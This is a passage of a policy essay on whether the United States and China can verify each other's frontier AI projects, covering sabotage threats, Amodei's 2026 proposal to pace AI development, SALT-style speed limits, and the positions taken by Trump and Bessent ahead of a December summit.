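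The two countries would not see each other equally well. The same article argues that American companies have poor security, and that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. However, leading Chinese companies publish many of their models. If the United States could see less than China, it would more often have to choose between ignoring a suspicion and attacking on weak evidence.

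Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang know that observation is imperfect. They want states to develop ways to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services, and they expect AI to help with verification once dangerous work needs less compute. A reply in AI Frontiers argues that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late, but that the proposal is still a necessary starting point.

A treaty could reduce both kinds of mistake, because a government that sees a 14 per cent chance of a secret project could ask for an inspection before taking more drastic action. The threat of sabotage could also support a treaty, because a state caught cheating would have more to lose. But a state that expects to be bombed as soon as inspectors find something suspicious will be less willing to let them in.

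### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that safety work could not keep up with AI capabilities, which had been advancing much faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026). He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft.

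The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four levels of cooperation with China that Amodei proposed, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei modelled this on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. The article is right about satellites. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to measure the speed of research, but China would have to believe their reports, and the evaluators would have no access to a secret military project.

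The same article applies the race model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay. In one of the model's outcomes, both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other will continue. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to the article, Amodei assumes the second. If he is right, better verification would show the Americans that China was still racing, but would not make it stop. In the model, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips does not make it more afraid. Verification can help much more in the first case, where only the fear of being cheated prevents a pause.

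Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If American leaders mean this, they consider G enormous, and Chinese officials have reason to doubt any American promise they cannot check closely. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

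The American position was less clear by late November. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to watch it", VOA reported. On 20 November he justified the planned joint guardrails by saying that superintelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ. Bessent said the same day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

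Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, the US government will find it easier to supervise its companies' chips, but foreign governments will find it harder because fewer of those chips will be in countries that could let them inspect them.

Without any checks, each side may still keep the understanding on human control of military AI, because its own generals want to stay in control. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A human would still be involved, so it would be hard even to say whether anyone had broken the promise.

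In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation. Such laws could help the US government answer for its companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do so. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

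Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If their guardrails are limited to the incident reports and shared testing methods that Bessent described, the agreement will be worth keeping even if neither country can find the other's secret projects. A limit on training would be a much bigger step, and neither president has offered one so far.
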